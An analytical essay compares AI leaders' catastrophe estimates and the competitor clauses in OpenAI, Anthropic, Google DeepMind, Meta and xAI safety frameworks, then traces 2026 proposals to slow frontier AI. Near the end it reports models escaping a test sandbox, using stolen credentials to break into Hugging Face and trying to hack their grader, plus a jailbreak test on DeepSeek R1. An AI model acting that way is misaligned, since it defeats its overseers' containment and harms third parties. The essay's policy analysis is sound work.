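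Separating the paths is more informative if the speaker puts a number on each. Someone who expects a 2 per cent risk on a careful path and a 40 per cent risk on a careless one, and thinks the two paths equally likely, would give an overall figure of 21 per cent. You can't tell from that figure how much the risk depends on which path is taken. Amodei gave no number for either path, so his listeners could not tell whether "very low" meant one in a hundred or one in a million.

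He then told Cooper that if the industry went too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", which would make the probability of things going wrong very high. That makes a rival's victory one way things could go wrong, so part of Amodei's earlier 25 per cent may have been the chance that an authoritarian state wins, which he hopes to reduce by staying ahead. If so, the figure is not the risk he would accept to beat China.

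In a CBS interview broadcast the next day, Amodei said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks and argued against a ban, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*. He said a ban would deprive the world of new medicines, and that China and other authoritarian countries would build the technology anyway. But in the same interview he also said "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

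Musk has justified continued AI development without mentioning China. After xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome and would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". A year later he told The Economist that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He argued this because he thought the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all", and he doubted that anyone could stop AI anyway. The rival he described was Google. He had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to it, and he now thought this had sped up AI.

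The Economist's editor asked Musk whether he still put the chance of the end of humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He talked about the heat death of the universe and gave no figure. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. The transcript attributes the reply "Yes, but you can't do anything about it" to Musk. If he said it, this is the only remark in this section in which a leader accepts a stated probability of death. But the transcript wrongly attributes his account of founding OpenAI, a few seconds later, to the interviewer, so the "yes" may not be his either. The rocket comparison is also limited, because an AI developer risks other people's lives as well as his own.

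Hassabis has treated competition mainly as a danger. He told Axios (2025) at the Paris summit that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He thinks China is only months behind, but he argued against a pause on the grounds that "today's AI systems" did not warrant one, according to Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*. That judgement depends on how dangerous current models are, so it could change as they improve.

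In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him alongside AI researchers who wanted to slow down. Taken literally, Bessent's position would justify accepting any level of danger from American AI.

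### The nearest things to a limit

In November 2026 Amodei came closer to stating how much risk he would accept. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that risks can never fall to "precisely zero", but "with the right choices, we can make them very small" (Amodei, 2026). In this sentence he describes what he thinks developers can achieve, but does not specify how small a risk must be before they may go ahead.

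Later in the essay, Amodei says a pause is undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition for stopping is weak because it depends on whether safe AI is possible at all. Someone could believe that it is possible and still think the next model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and Amodei's condition would not require them to stop.

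Zvi Mowshowitz objects on his Substack, thezvi, that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out if he were wrong. Amodei's remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 lend the objection some support. He said that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it, and that testing beforehand gives "no way to be sure".

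Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would, his objection to pausing is mostly about rivals. Mowshowitz suspects he would refuse, which would mean that the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety are enough to keep him going even without competition from China.

It is also hard to infer from Amodei's position a limit on the risk he would accept. He writes that he helped found Anthropic in the belief that it could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without the company. On that view, even a very high estimate of total risk would be no reason to leave the field. The promise to stop is still consistent with this view, because if nobody could build AI safely, Anthropic's care would no longer reduce the danger and the company would lose its main reason for taking part.

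OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Pachocki did not say what degree would be sufficient or how much risk would remain.

Some researchers were more specific about the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10 per cent within the next decade. Curi and colleagues report that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger was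 still at the company, although he and Coxon both thought that AI might kill everyone.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in the same week. He saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He also expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it "without more robust alignment". A board could turn that expectation into a rule by forbidding the company to build superintelligence until alignment was more robust, but Christiano's statement did not propose this.

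Coxon also claimed, as quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Outsiders cannot check this, but if he is right, the leaders' published estimates understate how likely they think catastrophe is.

### What repeated estimates can reveal

Suppose three chief executives each put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent in both 2023 and 2025, and all three keep building. The first has always been willing to accept up to 30 per cent. The second would have stopped at 26 per cent in 2023, but became willing to accept 40 per cent after DeepSeek's success. The third has no limit. All three make the same public statements and behave the same way, although the race with China changed only the second one's tolerance. Continued building therefore shows at most that a leader's limit, if he has one, is higher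 than his estimate. A leader who counts only the risk his own company adds might keep building even if his estimate of the total risk is above his limit.

Amodei's record has the same problem. His 2025 figure was at the top of the range he gave in 2023, before DeepSeek became famous, and he had changed his description of the event in between. So there is little sign that Chinese progress changed his estimate of the danger, and we can't tell from these numbers whether it changed how much danger he would accept. It would be better evidence if a leader named a limit in advance and carried on after his own estimate passed it, or said that he would stop at a lower risk if China were further behind.

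### Aircraft and reactors

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Hubinger's 10 per cent over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year. Since extinction would kill everyone, that is also each person's yearly risk of dying this way, and it is about 100 times the British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 per plant-year. The hourly risk is about 1.2 in a million, or 1,200 times the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

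These ratios are only rough, because the estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. Aircraft engineers can use failure records for parts and data from millions of hours of flight. Hubinger was judging systems that nobody has built, and Axios notes that inside a laboratory "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

The units don't match either. A plant-year measures exposure to one reactor, while Hubinger's estimate covers every AI developer in the world, and there is no agreed way to divide it among companies or models. The nuclear limit also concerns the death of an individual. Applying it to AI would be too lenient in that respect, because it leaves out the further loss if everyone dies at once.

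Rivalry further complicates the comparison with aviation. When an airline grounds an unsafe plane, its passengers can usually take a safer one. AI leaders who cite China believe that if they stopped, a less careful developer might take their place and leave the public in more danger. A regulator would not let an airline fly an unsafe plane just because a rival's was worse, but it can also ground the rival's plane. No authority can yet stop both American and Chinese AI developers.

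## What do company safety rules allow when a rival is less careful?

Since no authority can stop every developer, companies have had to decide for themselves what to do if a rival takes fewer precautions, and several have done so in their safety frameworks. OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under published conditions, after another developer's careless release. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise that it would hold back dangerous models no matter what its competitors did. Neither company's provision mentions China.

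### OpenAI: an exception with conditions

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It then rated the model again with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. The framework had no exception for what rivals did.

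The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sorts dangerous models into two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI used to rate models again after adding safeguards, but it called that method flawed and now assesses how well each safeguard works. It therefore decides whether to release a model by judging whether the remaining risk is small enough.

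The competitor clause is in a section on marginal risk, the danger that one developer adds to what others create. It covers a case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area", on these conditions:

- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this.
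- It must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".
- It must share information to back up the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

The clause applies to each area separately, so a rival's weak biological safeguards would not justify OpenAI relaxing its protections against cyberattacks.

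In its announcement *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", and it gave the conditions immediately afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. In a podcast for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) attributed a blunter sentence to OpenAI's rules: "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The framework does not contain that sentence, and its clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements but does not oblige it to.

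The critics still have a point, because some of the conditions are easy to meet. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can weaken its own a lot and still be more protective than the rival. The main limit is then the judgement about overall risk, and OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase. It is also unclear whether the clause could end a halt in development. OpenAI promised to stop further development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards, and a complete stop may not count as a "level of safeguards" that it can adjust.

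A rival can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This includes any public evidence of how well other developers have protected their models. The group could therefore judge safeguards sufficient partly because a rival had already raised that baseline risk. OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment, because it would not have lowered its stated requirement, but it does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

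The committee only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without its participation. At OpenAI, the executives who compete with the rival therefore decide whether the rival's behaviour justifies weaker safeguards, though the board's Safety and Security Committee can review their decision and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI has since written a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

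### Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023–2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of 19 September 2023, made a firmer promise to pause training or delay release if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, until the measures caught up. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in one emergency, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments and would explain its case publicly as far as possible.

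This provision is the closest of those discussed here to the race framing, because it described a situation with a hostile state and a dangerous delay. But it applied only if a catastrophe was imminent, so a Chinese company that had merely caught up with Anthropic would not have met the condition.

The second version, of 15 October 2024, had a broader exception in a footnote, which no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. It applied if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because it would be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

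Anthropic, the company best known for promising to pause, therefore had a closely similar clause before OpenAI introduced its own in April 2025. OpenAI's was stricter in requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless rival, while Anthropic's was stricter in requiring Anthropic to lobby for regulation.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself in its opening lines as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Most readers would have noticed this promise but missed the footnote.

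### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic dropped what it described as a requirement to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now thought that the combined risk from all developers was what mattered to society. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

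The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once AI can largely automate AI research, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of its AI development and published risk reports. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

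What remains of the promise to pause is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The appendix requires Anthropic to delay such a model in two situations:

- Anthropic has the model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it stops believing that it has "a significant lead".
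- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safety measure if it is much better than Anthropic's own and no more costly to adopt, though the company would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

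Neither duty to delay applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation the race framing describes, or when Anthropic cannot tell how close or careful its competitors are. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. This is a larger change than adding another exception would have been, because the 2024 policy required Anthropic to hold back unless it had grounds for an exception, and now it has to hold back only if it has evidence about its rivals.

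Amodei's essays discuss how far the United States is ahead of China, whereas the appendix considers Anthropic's lead over every competitor, including American ones. If the best Chinese models were two years behind but OpenAI was a month behind, the appendix would not require Anthropic to delay, even though the United States would have plenty of time for caution. A required delay can also shrink Anthropic's lead until the requirement no longer applies. If Anthropic were nine months ahead and paused for eight, it might no longer consider its lead significant and could then resume, even if the model was no safer.

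Anthropic's policy does not contain the rule described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, which reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy is more permissive than the newspaper suggested in that the prospect of a competitor soon having a highly capable model is enough to remove the duty that comes with being in the lead, even if no rival has released anything. It is also stricter in one respect, because Anthropic plans to keep its protections against known biological weapons whatever its rivals release.

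Anthropic added a procedure for arguments about marginal risk. If it thinks the industry's models pose a high risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must discuss this in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report must compare Anthropic's models and precautions with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version.

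The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. OpenAI can use its competitor clause without asking its board first, though the board may reverse the decision.

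### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. First, tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, so their results were a weak argument for joint action. Second, the political climate was against regulation and favoured competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that defending a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Only the remark about competitiveness relates to a race between countries, and the announcement does not mention China.

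*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, reports another argument for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. That gave the company a reason not to declare it, which might have misled the public about the risk. The argument is plausible, but it would apply to any rule that penalizes a company for an honest finding. It could also support having outsiders make the finding.

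Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset. He said that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he granted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and said Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic could simply have said from the start that its commitment depended on others. The commenter called the change "massive" and thought the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional.

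The earlier texts support both of them. In 2023, and more broadly in 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules, so it never made an unconditional promise. But both exceptions required another actor to be creating a serious danger, and Anthropic admits that this has not happened. It wrote in February that "this situation has not yet arisen", referring to its scenario in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it. It therefore abandoned the pledge in anticipation of reckless rivals, which neither exception would have allowed.

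Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He gave it credit for saying so in advance, but thought it had made trust harder to build between laboratories and with governments. If he is right, the change does harm that Anthropic's argument about collective action leaves out. A developer is more likely to hold back if it believes its rivals will keep their word, and Anthropic, which had promised the most, had just shown that such promises can change. In a second article, Mowshowitz described the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

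Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to its list of versions (2026), version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2, of 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it a say in who conducts them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 8 July, repeats the company's argument about collective action and its statement that the feared situation has not arisen, and keeps an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

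### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said that its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It presented the safeguards as recommendations for the industry, which would protect society only if all the relevant organisations provided similar protection. OpenAI's clause requires a confirmed case of carelessness, but Google DeepMind's statement sets no such test. It also doesn't oblige the company to stay more protective than its rivals or to announce a change.

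The reasoning works best for theft. If three companies have equally capable models and one stores its model carelessly, a thief can steal that one and ignore the other two. The reasoning works much less well for loss of control, because a rival's carelessness does not make Google's model easier to control.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, includes marginal risk in its definitions. Meta describes scenarios that could end in catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. If it would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops developing the model. If the model would help significantly but not be enough on its own, Meta does not release it until it has reduced the risk. Once a rival releases a model that can do the same, Meta's model may no longer meet the "uniquely enable" test, so Meta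 can apply less strict limits without making an exception to its rules.

OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when it chose which dangers to track, and like Meta it looks for harms that are "net new". But OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release in 2026 cannot lower a model's rating from High.

xAI is the only one of the five companies to put numbers in its acceptance criteria. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it may deploy a model if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like biological or chemical weapons. For loss of control, the model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it believes to be true. Neither figure changes when a rival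 releases a model.

These figures are failure rates on tests, not probabilities of disaster. A refusal rate depends on which questions the testers ask and how hard they try to get round the safeguards. Suppose a model answers 5 per cent of restricted queries, and a user rewords the same request 20 times. If each attempt is independent, the user has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Causing an epidemic would also require materials, skill and intent. The chance of a catastrophe could therefore be far above or far below 5 per cent.

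The honesty figure is even less like a probability of catastrophe. A model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases would pass and one that lied in 51 per cent would fail, although that difference is almost useless for predicting whether either would escape human control. An outsider with access to the tests could, however, check whether xAI had met its criteria, which nobody could do for a promise to keep the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent.

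### The provisions compared

| Provision | Whose conduct matters | Marginal risk | Who decides | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer | Yes | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Required |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state | No; an emergency defence | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Public explanation as far as possible |
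| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another frontier developer | Yes | Anthropic | Must acknowledge the overall risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Any competitor | Yes, with a special procedure | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if marginal risk is a major reason | In a Risk Report, possibly redacted |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations in the field | Implied | Google's internal governance bodies | Not required |
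| Meta, February 2025 | Nobody's by name; compares a model with what already exists | Yes, in the definition of the threshold | Meta's leadership | Not required |
| xAI, August 2025 (numerical criteria) | Nobody's | No | No exception to decide on | No exception to announce |

No company's safety rules name China, and only Anthropic's abandoned emergency provision singles out a state. A careless release by a developer in San Francisco would count as much as one by DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Anthropic's current policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules. It also says that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to the security of their models. A Chinese company could in principle belong to such a regime.

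### A rival with weak biological safeguards

Suppose a rival releases a model that can help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and its safeguards are easy to bypass. Suppose also that each of the five companies is about to release a model with the same ability.

OpenAI would still class its own model as High, because it compares the model with the tools of 2021. The model would need strong security and protections against misuse before release. To relax these requirements, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival's model was as capable as it seemed and lacked comparable safeguards.

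OpenAI would then have to assess the effect on overall risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival's model helps 60 per cent of the people who try to misuse it, and that OpenAI's would help 1 per cent with full safeguards or 20 per cent with weaker ones. If everyone who failed with one model tried the other, and the results were independent, at least one model would help 60.4 per cent of them under OpenAI's full safeguards and 68 per cent under the weaker ones. OpenAI's model would still be far more protective than its rival's, but weakening the safeguards would have enabled roughly another eight in every hundred would-be attackers. OpenAI's chief executive would decide whether that increase is "meaningful", and the board could reverse his decision. If he approved the change, OpenAI would have to acknowledge it publicly and share evidence that its safeguards were still better than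 the rival's.

Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic would keep its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers and controls against theft. It promised to maintain or improve these for known biological weapons, and plans to do so regardless of what other companies do. The appendix on competitors would not apply, because a model counts as highly capable based on its ability to speed up research. Under the 2024 policy, the rival's release could have allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards. The rewrite that ended the general pledge to pause therefore made the rule firmer in this case, at least until Anthropic revises the policy again.

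The result would be different if the models could help experts create new weapons worse than any known disease. Anthropic recommends that every developer then have protection strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. But Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing level of protection to more uses and to propose ways for policymakers to detect and respond to such threats. If it thought the industry's overall risk was high, it could still go ahead by arguing that it added little to it. The board and the trust would have to agree if that argument played a major role in the decision.

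Google DeepMind would normally require its internal governance bodies to approve a case that the model is safe to release. It could also decide that the rival's behaviour had made some of its own safeguards less worthwhile, since it has said that adopting them might depend on others. It has not set out steps for making that decision.

With the rival's model available, Meta could say that its own model did not uniquely enable an attack, and so avoid the requirement to stop development. It would still have to consider whether its model gave attackers significant help, which might prevent the model's release. xAI's limit of one answer in 20 would not change.

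### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

No developer is publicly known to have used such a provision. The lack of any public report is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't, because it promised to announce any adjustment. It is weak evidence for Google DeepMind and Meta, because neither has to tell anyone that a rival's conduct affected its decision.

A company may also have little need for a competitor clause. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI in 2026 that they could not tell whether its new model, Astra, was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the chief executive accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, so the company could have released Astra without mentioning a competitor.

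Anthropic's appendix may have become relevant in November 2026. By then Anthropic had redefined its threshold for highly capable models. A model could now meet the threshold if Anthropic observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

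If Anthropic expects to have a highly capable model soon, the February wording of the appendix would require it to delay only when it has clear evidence of a lead, or when all its close competitors are demonstrably careful and it is not yet as careful as they are. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was also considering another revision, to preserve human control over the development of its models.

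On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it did so because safety and security measures had to keep up with development. Anthropic had reserved the right to pause at any time, so the decision does not show that it believed the appendix required a pause.

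## How did leaders who warn of China come to propose slowing down?

In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's pause on new releases, Amodei asked Congress to slow down every American frontier developer. Six months earlier, his company had published a paper on how the United States could get further ahead of China, and in November he still wanted that lead. As in 2025, he planned to hold China back with export controls and use some of the lead for safety. But he and other AI leaders were now saying what they would slow down and, in some cases, by how much.

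### From a longer lead to a power to block releases

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models and sped up AI adoption in democracies. Anthropic thought such measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open, and Chinese developers have used American chips to catch up with or even overtake their American rivals.

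The paper's proposals would slow Chinese companies, mainly by limiting their computing power, but would not slow American ones. Anthropic cited a projection that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thought they would go best if the United States was far ahead.

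Anthropic repeated Amodei's argument that a close race discourages caution, and added that it would make governments hesitate to regulate. It also thought Chinese developers were less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In US government tests that used a common trick to get round safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Such figures support a high value for r, the chance in the break-even calculation that a rival's AI causes a catastrophe. But they measure protection against misuse, and a model that refuses every malicious request could still escape its developer's control.

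In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed binding limits on American companies. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, under a system based on aircraft regulation.

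In March 2025 Anthropic had told the White House that testing should be compulsory only if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. Amodei now thought this evidence existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that it could help attackers disrupt banks and infrastructure.

Amodei's June proposal would hold back a dangerous model for as long as it failed the tests, but would not limit how fast companies developed new models. It would apply whether or not China had similar rules. He still wanted democracies to form the coalition he had proposed in 2024 and deny chips to adversaries. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

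### A break-in and a change of pace

In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to Inc. Russia, 1,178 people signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier AI if necessary, but did not call for a slowdown yet. Because the work would be international, a slowdown would presumably have included China. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter.

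Altman said on a podcast that summer that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare. In 2023 he had criticised a letter calling for a six-month pause for missing most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Inc. Russia, citing the technology site TechCrunch, attributes his change of view partly to an incident in July. During an internal test, several OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said no earlier incident had affected him so strongly. He still opposed direct government regulation of models, and OpenAI proposed that independent industry bodies check them instead.

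In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, neither of which was a change in China's position. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents pursued targets nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

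Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and protect them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology.

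Each of Amodei's three steps would need wider cooperation than the one before. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees, whatever other companies did. Limiting the pace of progress would require companies in democracies to coordinate, and some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, given how hard it would be to verify compliance. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He still supported export controls and wanted stronger measures against theft and distillation.

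Altman agreed within days that the industry should pace itself. In a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI had begun to write safety cases, explicit arguments that a step is safe enough, before major runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. He said companies should not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, and that they would need the government's help mainly with international coordination.

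Altman had also broadened his view of the danger. In 2024 he had presented a choice between democratic AI led by the United States and authoritarian AI. He now warned against letting any one country or company gain too much power.

### Two proposals in one day

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. He suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

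The government would also have more power than in his June proposal. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) quotes passages saying that it could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. The July break-in happened during an internal test, so a government that could only stop releases would have had no power to prevent it.

Amodei's law would bind American companies without requiring China to adopt anything similar. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh that rivalry against safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei believes, especially because China might struggle to advance the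 frontier once it had caught up.

The other ways to restrain China include three export bills called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Together they would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that had to pass before the end of 2026. Democratic victories in the midterm elections had also made a safety law more likely.

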